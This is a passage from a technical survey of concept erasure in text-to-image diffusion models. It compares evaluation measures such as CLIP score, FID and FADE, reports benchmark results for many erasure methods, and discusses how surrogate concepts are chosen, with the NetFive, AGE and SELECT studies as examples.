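The thirteen-method comparison can't confirm this, because Wang and colleagues didn't vary the surrogate within a method. It does show that other choices matter a lot. UCE and RECE both used the empty prompt as the surrogate, but UCE kept 89% of neighbours and RECE kept 56%, though RECE also erased more. When the erased concept was "castle", SEOT removed it from 98% of pictures and kept 98% of the neighbours, while STEREO removed it completely and kept 32%. Most of STEREO's damage there was therefore avoidable, at least for prompts that name the concept.

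If the theorem's assumptions hold, any robust erasure moves the activations for other concepts by at least $\kappa(1 - \varepsilon)/L$ on average. No choice of surrogate can reduce this minimum, and a developer can lower it only by accepting a higher chance that the erased concept appears. The bound does not determine how many images of neighbouring concepts a model must lose.

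## Measuring what the model can still generate

If an edit left an image generator able to draw only black squares, the model would never draw the erased concept, so a test that looks only for that concept would give the edit a perfect score. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this always-black model to argue that erasure scores are not enough on their own. Researchers therefore use other measures as well. The table shows how the always-black model would do on four of these measures, alongside a second model that draws black squares only for the erased concept.

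| Measure | What it compares | Usual prompts | Always black | Black for the erased concept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Each picture with a classifier's idea of the concept | Erased | Perfect | Perfect |
| CLIP score | Each picture with its prompt | Kept | Poor | Unchanged |
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | A set of generated pictures with a reference set | Kept | Very poor | Unchanged |
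| FADE | The edited model with a retrained one | Erased | Poor | Poor |

### Detection accuracy

Detection accuracy is the share of pictures generated from prompts for the erased concept in which a classifier does not find that concept. The classifier can count degenerate outputs as successful erasures, and it can also find the concept in pictures that don't contain it. *Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion. The detector NudeNet then flagged nine generated pictures for exposed female breasts, but seven were false alarms. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet also often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, and instead uses a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures).

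Two newer measures check whether pictures for erased prompts are still useful. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how often no recognisable person remains after nudity erasure, so a black square counts as a failure. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a language model to list what the prompt mentions besides the erased concept, and a vision-language model to check whether each item appears. If Mickey Mouse is erased and the prompt puts him beside a bicycle, a picture of the bicycle alone would pass, but a black square would fail. They leave nudity out of this test because it tends to influence the whole prompt.

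### CLIP score and FID

CLIP is a network that turns pictures and texts into vectors, placing a picture close to captions that suit it. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector $v$ and the prompt's vector $w$:

$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{v \cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}.$$

Some papers multiply the score by 100. On kept prompts, a score below the original model's suggests damage. On erased prompts, a low score could mean either that the concept is gone or that the whole picture is useless.

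The CLIP score also falls surprisingly little when pictures become useless. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, one badly damaged model lost 43% of its CLIP score on harmless prompts, while a measure based on questions about the picture fell by 93% on another set of harmless prompts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differ. The CLIP score can also miss mistakes in detail because it is a single measure of similarity. A picture of a brown banana and a green dog contains every element of "a green banana and a brown dog", so its score may be nearly as high as that of a correct picture.

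To compute FID, researchers pass both sets of pictures through a recognition network, which converts each picture into a list of features. They then compare the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features in the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

A lower FID is better. The always-black model would have a very high FID, because its mean is far from that of real photographs and its covariance is zero. But the formula doesn't include the prompts, so shuffling the pictures among them would leave the FID unchanged. A model that generates attractive pictures of the wrong things can therefore have a low FID.

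FID can also improve while variety declines. In *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, Wu, Le and colleagues (2024) introduced the EraseDiff method and used it to repeat Heng and Soh's test of erasing airplanes from a ten-class model. With noise as the surrogate, FID on the other nine classes improved from 9.6 to 7.6, the best result in the comparison. But recall, which measures how much of the variety in real pictures the model reproduces, fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the kept pictures.

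FID can also miss damage that the chosen prompts do not test. Moon and colleagues compute it on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Few of those captions are likely to mention a lynx, so a model that lost the ability to generate lynxes when cats were erased could score almost as well as before. FID cannot be used to evaluate images generated from prompts for the erased concept, because there is no agreed set of correct pictures to compare them with. Moon and colleagues instead score each of these images with a model that predicts how attractive people would find it.

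### FADE

Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), which Cho and colleagues proposed, compares the edited model with one retrained without the unwanted data. With $p_r$ for the retrained model's distribution of pictures and $p_u$ for the edited model's, on the same prompt,

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x)}{p_u(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x)}{p_r(x)}\right].$$

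The first term is large when the edited model rarely produces what the retrained model produces, and the second is large when the retrained model rarely produces what the edited model produces. Together they are the KL divergence in both directions, so FADE is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers mainly compute it on the erased prompts. Because it requires a retrained model, it is limited in practice to small benchmarks.

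FADE measures difference from the retrained model, which isn't the same as uselessness. Suppose that a model retrained without springers draws a fox for "English springer" 98% of the time, and a generic dog or a blank square 1% of the time each. One edited model draws the dog 98% of the time and the other two images 1% each. Another does the same with the blank square. Both have a FADE of

$$2 \times 0.97 \times \ln 98 \approx 8.9,$$

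although only the first gives the user a dog. Any surrogate that differs from the retrained model's guess raises FADE, however useful it is.

The table shows scores from the tests in which Cho and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style.

| Model | FADE | FID | Other styles recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 108.2 | 49.0 | 98% |
| Retrained with another random seed | 1.9 | 49.8 | 93% |
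| Scissorhands | 149.2 | 102.4 | 51% |
| ESD | 209.4 | 67.8 | 72% |
| SalUn | 216.9 | 59.0 | 94% |
| EraseDiff | 327.8 | 78.9 | 66% |

Scissorhands has the best FADE of the four methods and the worst results in the other two columns. The same was true for Monet but not for Picasso. George and colleagues also found a mismatch between FADE and FID in *TILDE*. Averaged over three styles, Scissorhands and UCE had similar FADEs, 150 and 138, but their FIDs were 171.3 and 14.8.

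The way Cho and colleagues estimate FADE may be part of the reason. They can't compute a diffusion model's exact probabilities, so they use the difference between the two models' denoising errors. They assume the error bound is about equally loose for both models because the models share a design and most of their training data. The assumption is weaker for a badly damaged model. Blank or repetitive pictures may also be easy for both models to denoise, which would make the second term small.

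### Nudity removal with sixteen methods

Komaei Koma and colleagues measured what edited models could still generate after sixteen methods had removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested two versions of one method, ResAlign, for a total of seventeen edited models. They measured erasure with 200 prompts that had produced nudity in the original model.

Most of the study concerns harmless prompts that combine several requirements. T2I-CompBench++ tests whether a model draws objects with the right colours, shapes and textures, in the right positions and numbers, and whether it handles other relations and complex scenes. GenEval tests single objects, pairs of objects, colours, positions and counting. The researchers excluded any prompt that contained the erased concept.

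They also had ChatGPT rewrite the nudity prompts to remove only the nudity, turning "a naked man" into "a man", for example. A question-answering model then checked the pictures generated from these neutral prompts. The table gives the results for ten of the seventeen models, with changes relative to the original model.

| Method | Nudity erased | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Neutral versions | FID |
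|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | – | – | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +0.9% | −2.9% | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −15.9% | −36.6% | 18.8 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −11.1% | −9.2% | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −4.1% | −1.8% | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.5% | −14.7% | 18.3 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | Not tested | −11.4% | 18.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −10.2% | −64.5% | 18.5 |
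| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −70.2% | −74.4% | 23.0 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −96.5% | −80.6% | 49.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −96.5% | −92.7% | 73.1 |

The models in the last three rows had collapsed on harmless prompts, even though their erasure results were among the best in the study. The original model drew a single requested object correctly in 93% of GenEval's pictures, compared with 33% for SalUn, 6% for EraseDiff and 4% for Scissorhands. SalUn and Scissorhands often produced the same few backgrounds, such as brick walls, for different prompts and random seeds. EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the centre of the picture, whatever position the prompt specified.

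AdvUnlearn shows that FID can miss large losses in what a model can generate. Its FID was only 0.6 worse than the original model's, but its T2I-CompBench++ score fell by more than a third. It drew single objects as well as before, but often left out the first object when a prompt named several. Its success rate on pairs of objects fell from 35% to 20%.

The less damaged models also got worse at drawing pairs of objects. Excluding the three collapsed models, the nine others tested on GenEval drew single objects correctly 92% of the time on average, about as often as the original model. They drew pairs correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 35% for the original, a loss that a test with one object per prompt would have missed.

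UCE's average gain of 1.2% includes increases of 16% for shape and 6% for texture and a drop of 22% for positions in the picture plane, so it doesn't mean that the edit improved the model overall. On GenEval, the edited model drew pairs of objects correctly 27% of the time. The original model placed objects correctly only 3% of the time on GenEval, so percentage changes in that category can come from a few pictures.

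Komaei Koma and colleagues' results show that strong erasure doesn't require the collapse seen in the last three rows. ACE and ResAlign-u erased at least 99.5% of the nudity with little loss on T2I-CompBench++. Their losses were mostly close to the erased concept, where they did 11% to 15% worse on the neutral versions of the nudity prompts. MACE did worse than UCE at both erasing nudity and preserving composition. The trade-off between the two is therefore less consistent than the researchers describe.

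### Why the surrogates cannot explain these losses alone

Among published methods for erasing nudity, those that use uninformative surrogates do not produce the worst results, which is evidence against such surrogates being the main cause of collapse.

| Method | Surrogate for nudity | How it changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | The empty prompt | Solves an equation for the cross-attention matrices |
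| SalUn | "A person wearing clothes" | Trains the weights most relevant to the erased data |
| Scissorhands | None named | Resets the most relevant weights, then retrains |
| EraseDiff | "A photo of pokemon" | Trains on erasure and preservation together |

UCE did by far the least damage even though its surrogate is the least informative, whereas SalUn lost almost half its score with the most sensible one. Pokémon are a specific but irrelevant replacement for nudity, and Scissorhands damaged the model severely with no named surrogate. The brick walls don't resemble clothed people or anything else in the table, which suggests broad damage to the weights. These comparisons assume that Komaei Koma and colleagues kept each method's published surrogate.

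The methods differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show that surrogates are harmless either. Scissorhands begins by estimating how much each weight $\theta_j$ matters to the erased data, from the product of the weight and the gradient of the loss:

$$s_j \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right].$$

Scissorhands replaces the weights most sensitive to the data being erased with random numbers, which also destroys whatever those weights did for other concepts. A second stage trains the model to do well on kept data and badly on erased data, and removes from each update any part that would help the model relearn the erased data. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that it remains difficult to balance erasure against image quality.

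EraseDiff handles the balance differently. At each step, Wu and colleagues compute the gradient $g_r$ of the loss on kept data and the gradient $g_e$ of the erasure loss, and move the weights against

$$g_r + \lambda g_e, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \eta - \frac{g_e \cdot g_r}{\|g_e\|_2^2}\right\}.$$

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and $\lambda$ grows, so erasure gets more weight when it conflicts with preservation. In tests that always used noise as the surrogate, FID tended to get worse as $\eta$, which the developer sets, rose, and also when the method approximated the best possible erasure more closely. Training settings can therefore reduce quality even if the surrogate stays the same.

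Settings may also explain why EraseDiff's results vary so much between studies. Wu and colleagues report an FID of 17.0 after erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas Komaei Koma and colleagues report 73.1. The first study used 30,000 images and the second 10,000, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two studies report similar figures for ESD (15.8 and 18.0) and SalUn (25.1 and 23.0). When Wu and colleagues used "a person wearing clothes" as the surrogate instead of Pokémon, FID was still only 19.6. EraseDiff and SalUn also kept most of their accuracy on unrelated concepts when Wang and colleagues compared thirteen methods, though that study erased objects instead of nudity. The collapse may therefore be due more to particular runs than to the methods themselves.

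The methods also erased different amounts. UCE left nudity in 6.5% of the pictures, and nobody knows how much damage it would have done if it had removed nudity from all of them. To attribute a loss to the surrogate, researchers would need to change only the surrogate and compare models that erase the concept equally well.

### Similar concepts: EraseBench

*Erasure or Erosion?* tests the removal of one concept. *Erasing More Than Intended?* uses EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts that focuses on those related to the erased one. It covers objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, broader and narrower categories (goldfish and other fish), and pairs that often occur together, such as the sun and moon. Each concept has more than ten prompts, from simple to elaborate, and the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt. If a method needed a surrogate, they used the empty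 prompt.

The table shows how often CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised the prompted concept. The first two columns of results come from ten tests with objects.

| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
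| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Erasing artists did the most damage to similar concepts. After Receler or AdvUnlearn erased one artist, CLIP recognised the styles of similar artists less than half as often as before. Among objects, stronger erasure didn't always do more damage. Receler removed the erased object far more often than ESD did, but the two methods left similar objects about equally recognisable.

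A recognisable picture can still be badly drawn, and UCE reduces picture quality despite figures that make it look almost harmless. The researchers used a model trained on human ratings to score pictures for visible distortions, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. When "cat" was erased, the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn, so UCE did slightly worse than the other two. Common faults included misplaced body parts, cropped subjects and blurriness.

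Eleven people then compared 50 pairs of pictures of kept concepts. Each pair had one picture from the original model and one from the UCE model. They preferred the original for quality and lack of distortion, but the result was closer to neutral on how well the picture matched its label. The study is small, and its participants came from the researchers' own institution, but it supports the automated scores.

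The edited models also did worse than the original on questions about individual details. In the Gecko measure, a language model writes questions about the prompt and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. On kept concepts, the original model scored 77.6%, UCE 74.3%, AdvUnlearn 68.6% and MACE 67.9%. When the questions were only about whether an object was present, on prompts for objects similar to the erased one, the original scored 89.0% and the edited models scored between 67.1% and 83.1%.

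The researchers also tried to repair the damage by adding similar concepts to the retain set. When they added tigers and panthers, for example, a model with cats erased drew other cats better. But distortions remained, and the erased cat reappeared more as the number of similar concepts grew. The researchers showed these results in example pictures and gave no overall figures. A few trials with more specific surrogates gave no consistent improvement either.

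### Attributes and related categories: the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

Clean pictures of the right object can still have the wrong colour or material. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests this with the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, which uses 79 everyday objects from COCO in 11 broader categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and may add a size, a colour and a material. Each of these attributes has three options and can also be left out, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. Each model generated four pictures per prompt.

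The evaluation covered six methods and used CLIP and three vision-language models to check the images. All four gave similar results. The table uses the CLIP figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4. "Kept concepts" covers everything except the erased concept and its variants.

| Method | Kept concepts recognised | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 66.9% | 52.1% |
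| RECE | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 53.3% | 61.1% |

The edited models were less accurate on kept concepts that were closer to the erased one, whether the researchers measured closeness by the similarity of the text vectors or by the number of attributes that differed. For example, after they erased "blue couch", none of the edited models could draw a blue chair. Erasing one object can thus affect another of the same colour, even when a developer would want the model to treat them separately.

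These losses are much larger than those in the other studies. SPM did almost no damage when it removed nudity, but here it has the lowest accuracy on kept concepts. UCE and ESD largely spared unrelated concepts in the thirteen-method comparison. The SEE average includes both close and distant concepts, which may account for part of the difference, but a gap this large is hard to explain. The ranking of methods within the benchmark is probably more reliable than the absolute figures.

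The last column of the table shows how often a kept object took on an attribute meant for the erased one. The prompts describe the erased object and add a kept one, as in "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant", where the mistake would be a blue plant. The original model made this mistake in about a third of cases, and every edit raised the rate, by 17 to 26 percentage points. Attention maps for one example suggest how it happens. After the researchers erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

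Part of this effect may occur because erasure removes an object but leaves its description in the prompt. Once the couch is gone, "blue" can only describe the plant. A surrogate that replaced the couch with another piece of furniture might reduce the problem, but the benchmark doesn't vary the surrogate.

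## Which surrogates do least harm, and how to choose them

The few trials of different surrogates on EraseBench were inconclusive, but other researchers have run larger trials that change only the surrogate. These trials suggest that a concept closely related to the erased one usually does less harm than an empty prompt or an unrelated concept. The size of the difference depends heavily on the editing method.

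### Seven surrogates compared

Bui and colleagues built a test set called NetFive from 25 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its five groups are dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each contains a main concept, such as the English springer, and four related ones. To find the related concepts, they generated 500 pictures of the main concept and noted which other labels often appeared among an ImageNet classifier's ten best guesses. "Clumber spaniel" appeared for 315 of the 500 springer pictures and "border collie" for 39.

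They then generated 500 pictures of each concept before and after every edit. A picture counts as correct if the concept is among the classifier's five best guesses. If $G_0(c)$ is the share of correct pictures of concept $c$ before the edit and $G_{c_e}(c)$ the share after erasing $c_e$, the damage is

$$\Delta(c_e, c) = G_0(c) - G_{c_e}(c).$$

Allowing five guesses makes sense because the classifier easily confuses similar breeds. But a picture of the wrong spaniel can also count as correct, so the measure may miss some of the damage to close neighbours.

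With the empty prompt as the surrogate, the springer disappeared completely and the other dogs became much less recognisable, while most of the other 20 concepts hardly changed. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds a church bell), which got worse whatever the researchers erased. Even before erasure, the model drew them correctly only 60% to 80% of the time. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also left nearly all 25 concepts intact. The empty prompt therefore harmed neighbouring concepts and a few that the model had learned poorly, without collapsing the whole model. The pattern was the same in Stable Diffusion 2.1, except that the projector was fragile instead of the oboe.

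The damage was also asymmetric, in that erasing concept A could harm concept B more than erasing B harmed A. This fits the linear formula for a single matrix, because the overlap between A and B is the same in both directions but their distances from the surrogate can differ.

Next, Bui and colleagues took one concept from each group and erased it using each of seven surrogates in turn: a synonym, two related concepts, the broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. Synonyms did the least harm to other concepts but were the worst at erasing. Unrelated concepts did about as much harm as the empty prompt. Related concepts, such as "Clumber spaniel" for the English springer and "moving van" for the garbage truck, gave the best balance in all five groups.

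The broader category did badly, although Kumari and colleagues recommend it for Concept Ablation. Replacing "English springer" with "dog" still harmed the model's ability to generate the other breeds. Some concepts also remained recognisable. After Bui and colleagues mapped "garbage truck" to "truck", the classifier's five best guesses still included the garbage truck for 83% of pictures, compared with 91% for a French horn mapped to "musical instrument horn" and 78% for a cassette player mapped to "audio device". By their own definition of the score, these concepts had largely survived, though they describe the results as small losses in erasure. Counting all five guesses may exaggerate the problem, because the classifier could easily give "garbage truck" as its fourth or fifth guess for a picture of an ordinary truck.

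### Searching for a surrogate during training

Choosing a related concept by hand is slow when there are many concepts to erase, so Bui and colleagues automated the choice. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{c_e} \max_{c_s \in \mathcal{C}} \Bigl[\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_s)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_s) - \epsilon_\theta(c_s)\|_2^2\,\Bigr],$$

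where $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of candidate surrogates. The inner step looks for the candidate that makes the total loss largest, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The two steps alternate throughout training.

The model already predicts nearly the same noise for a phrase and its synonym, which makes the first term small, so the search avoids synonyms. The second term is large for candidates the edit has disturbed. NetFive showed that edits mainly disturb close neighbours, so this term should draw the search towards them.

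The first term also rewards distance from the erased concept, and on its own it would favour the least related candidate. The second term is zero for every candidate at the start of training, because the model hasn't changed yet. The surrogate stays close largely because Bui and colleagues limit the list to the 100 candidates whose text vectors are most similar to the erased concept's. In their sample pictures, the surrogate starts close to the erased concept and drifts towards less related ones as training continues.

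Testing all 100 candidates at every step would take too long, so AGE uses a weighted mixture of their text vectors and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. The weights come from a function called Gumbel-Softmax. In essence, candidate $i$ with score $\pi_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\bigl((\pi_i + g_i)/\gamma\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl((\pi_j + g_j)/\gamma\bigr)},$$

where $g_i$ is random noise and the temperature $\gamma$ controls how evenly the weight spreads. Suppose that two candidates have scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and ignore the noise. At a temperature of 1 they get 55% and 45% of the weight, while at 0.1, the setting in AGE, they get 88% and 12%. The surrogate is then mostly one concept with a little of another. Higher temperatures preserved other concepts less well.

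Mixing the text vectors of two concepts doesn't always produce a picture that blends them. When Bui and colleagues moved gradually from "English springer" to "church", the picture also changed gradually. Between "English springer" and "border collie", the picture switched abruptly when the share of "border collie" rose from 40% to 50%.

The main test used ten easily recognised ImageNet objects. In each of four runs, the researchers erased five from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept the other five. The first two results columns use the classifier's top five guesses, and the last uses only its top guess.

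| Method | Erased objects not recognised | Kept objects recognised | Kept objects recognised, best guess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% | 78.0% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 23.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial Preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% | 55.2% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 73.6% |

AGE kept the other objects almost as recognisable as before, but its erasure was slightly weaker than that of most of the other methods. The comparison with UCE is the least reliable, because UCE's settings may not have suited these tests. When Bui and colleagues later used UCE to erase all 25 NetFive concepts at once, the model recognisably drew only 0.1% of the kept ones. Other studies of UCE do not report such a collapse of the whole model at that scale.

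Adversarial Preservation, an earlier method from the same group, is a more useful comparison. It also finds and protects the concepts that an edit disturbs most, but it doesn't adapt the surrogate. AGE's second term protects whatever surrogate the search finds, so part of its benefit must come from better preservation rather than a better surrogate. The 16-point gap between the two methods suggests that the choice of surrogate matters as well. AGE's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Bui and colleagues compared it only with ESD. AGE preserved 83.4% of kept objects and ESD 75.5%, with erasure at 90.3% and 87.8% respectively.

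AGE's results on styles were less clear. Judging by CLIP scores, Adversarial Preservation erased artists' styles a little better, and AGE kept other styles a little better. For nudity, AGE's search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy". A detector then found exposed body parts in 1.5% of AGE's pictures, compared with 1.7% for Adversarial Preservation and 3.4% for UCE.

### The list of candidates

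AGE still needs people to supply a suitable list. Bui and colleagues tried four sources, keeping the 100 entries from each that were closest to the erased concept.

| Source of candidates | Erased objects not recognised | Kept objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 labels | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Tokens of the CLIP text encoder | 85.0% | 87.6% |
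| ChatGPT's suggestions | 41.8% | 96.5% |

ChatGPT was told to list 100 objects that resemble the erased one but are not the same. For "church", the search then selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the model still generated churches. These surrogates had the same fault as the synonyms in NetFive, because they preserved other concepts by barely changing the model.

ImageNet's labels worked best, but they had an advantage in this test. The classifier uses the same 1,000 labels, which ImageNet's makers defined as separate categories, so it can distinguish almost any surrogate on the list from the erased object. A developer who wants to erase a cartoon character or a living artist has no such list.

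In the 25-concept test, whether AGE had an advantage over ESD depended on the source of its candidates. With common English words, AGE erased 80% and kept 74%, about the same as ESD (78% and 72%). With ImageNet's labels, it erased only 66% but kept 92%.

### Sibling concepts

Choosing a surrogate by a fixed rule is simpler than searching for one. *Differential Vector Erasure* ranks the broader category above another member of the same category. NetFive suggests the opposite order, at least for methods that edit the weights, which Differential Vector Erasure does not.

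In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) favour a sibling exclusive concept, meaning one that belongs to the same parent category as the erased concept but can't be the same thing. (A different Zhang team proposed double projections.) *SELECT* first tests five types of surrogate on ten concepts, keeping the rest of the edit the same. The table's examples are for "corgi". "Suppression" is how far the model's response to the erased concept fell, and "damage" is how far its response to other concepts fell, both as a share of the original response.

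| Type of surrogate | Examples | Suppression | Damage to neighbours | Damage to a broad set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | "Pembroke corgi" | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Visually similar | "dachshund", "shiba inu" | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic or empty | "dog", empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling | "poodle", "beagle" | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated | "banana", "airplane" | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

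Sibling surrogates suppressed the concept more than generic ones did and caused slightly less damage to its neighbours. Unrelated surrogates suppressed it most but caused about twice the damage. For each point of suppression, neighbours lost 0.15 points with siblings, 0.18 with unrelated surrogates and 0.20 with generic ones, so siblings are the best choice by this measure, but not by much.

The low suppression figures don't necessarily mean that most of these edits failed, because the response appears to be a CLIP score, which stays well above zero even when the concept is gone. When SELECT later erased cats, for instance, recognition fell from 100% to 0%, but the CLIP score fell by only 24%, from 27.7 to 21.0.

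The boundary between the types is also unclear. "Dachshund" is classed here as visually similar to a corgi, and visually similar surrogates did worse than siblings. Yet SELECT chose "dachshund" as the surrogate for the corgi in the main experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that some concepts need a more carefully chosen surrogate than others. They moved one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and measured how much each weakened the concept. The effect was as concentrated as if it all came from about four of the 16 layers for celebrities, and about ten for objects and styles. Across seven types of surrogate, the edited models kept an average of 7% of their response to erased celebrities, 81% to erased objects and 86% to erased styles.

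These three averages are probably not comparable. Calculated back from the published figures, the original response was about 0.95 for celebrities, which matches a face detector's accuracy, and about 0.29 for objects, which is typical of a CLIP score. Within each category, concepts with more dispersed effects tended to be harder to erase, but the correlations were modest, mostly between 0.3 and 0.4. Because the researchers average over surrogates, they measure how hard a concept is to erase, not how much the choice of surrogate changes the result.

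### How SELECT chooses

SELECT picks a surrogate before any editing starts, so a developer can combine it with an existing method such as SPEED or MACE. A language model first proposes siblings. SELECT then removes those that people associate with the same things as the erased concept. If the concept is "blood", the associated words might be "red", "wound" and "stain", and a candidate that also suggests them could bring the blood back. A second language model, BERT, fills in the blank in sentences such as "A key visual cue of blood is ___". The score for a candidate $s$ is

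$$U(s, c_e) = \frac{\text{average probability of the associated words, given } s}{\text{average probability of the associated words, given } c_e},$$

and only the candidates with the lowest scores go on to the next step.

There, SELECT puts each remaining candidate into prompts written for the erased concept and checks whether the sentences still sound natural. The score is the average of

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{original prompt})}{\mathrm{PPL}(\text{prompt with the candidate})},$$

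where PPL is perplexity. If a prompt has a perplexity of 40 with "corgi" and 50 with "basset hound", the candidate scores 0.8. The candidate with the highest average becomes the surrogate, and the best of the others go into the retain set.

Both scores reflect how words occur together in text. An image model may represent the same concepts quite differently, and a rare breed could rank below a common one just because its name makes the sentence less predictable.

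The main object test combined SELECT with SPEED, the method constrained to leave kept concepts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues erased nine concepts separately and generated 200 pictures for each prompted concept. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the prompted concept, averaged over the nine edits.

| Surrogate | Erased object | Its synonyms | Neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
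| Empty prompt | 45.94% | 49.48% | 91.36% | 94.56% |
| "Ground" | 35.61% | 44.07% | 91.62% | 94.64% |
| Chosen by SELECT | 0.50% | 7.63% | 92.53% | 96.98% |

An empty surrogate can thus leave the concept in place. The average of 46% combines edits that worked with edits that did almost nothing. With the empty prompt, CLIP still recognised dogs in 97.5% of pictures and cats in 85%, but pigs in only 1.5%. One possible reason is that guidance amplifies whatever the edit leaves of a concept. Replacing "dog" with "cat" reduced recognition of dogs to 3%, and replacing "cat" with "dog" reduced recognition of cats to 0%.

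The same happened with nudity. The original model produced 647 detections of exposed body parts on a standard set of prompts. SPEED reduced this to 265 with the empty prompt as the surrogate, 75 with "a person wearing clothes", and 15 with SELECT's choice, a description of a gardener in overalls.

SELECT's gain on objects may not be due to the surrogate alone, because Zhang and colleagues also changed the retain set. When they erased "cat", SELECT protected raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves, whereas the edits with fixed surrogates protected pianos, keyboards, toasters, microphones and projectors. Protecting lions and tigers could explain why neighbours did slightly better. It is less likely to explain the stronger erasure, because SPEED can't use any direction that a kept concept occupies, so protecting similar animals should make cats harder to erase. An experiment with the same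 retain set for all three surrogates would show how much of the gain comes from the surrogate.

The celebrity test comes closer to that, because every edit used the same 100 kept people. The researchers erased 100 others, and the fixed surrogate was "a person". The last column is the harmonic mean of the share of erased celebrities who were not recognised and the share of kept celebrities who were.

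| Method and surrogate | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED, "a person" | 24.2% | 89.3% | 82.0 |
| SPEED, SELECT | 12.7% | 88.7% | 88.0 |
| MACE, "a person" | 2.5% | 79.0% | 87.3 |
| MACE, SELECT | 1.6% | 76.9% | 86.3 |

With SPEED, SELECT halved the recognition of erased celebrities with almost no loss in preservation. MACE already erased nearly all of them using "a person" as the surrogate, so there was little room for improvement, and a loss of two points among kept celebrities made the overall balance slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that surrogates chosen separately for 100 similar people can interfere with one another. For artists' styles, SELECT strengthened erasure and slightly weakened preservation under both methods.

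### When the choice matters less

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, found much smaller differences between surrogates. Their method, OCE, multiplies a key or value matrix $W$ by another matrix instead of adding a change to it:

$$W' = PW, \qquad P^{T}P = I.$$

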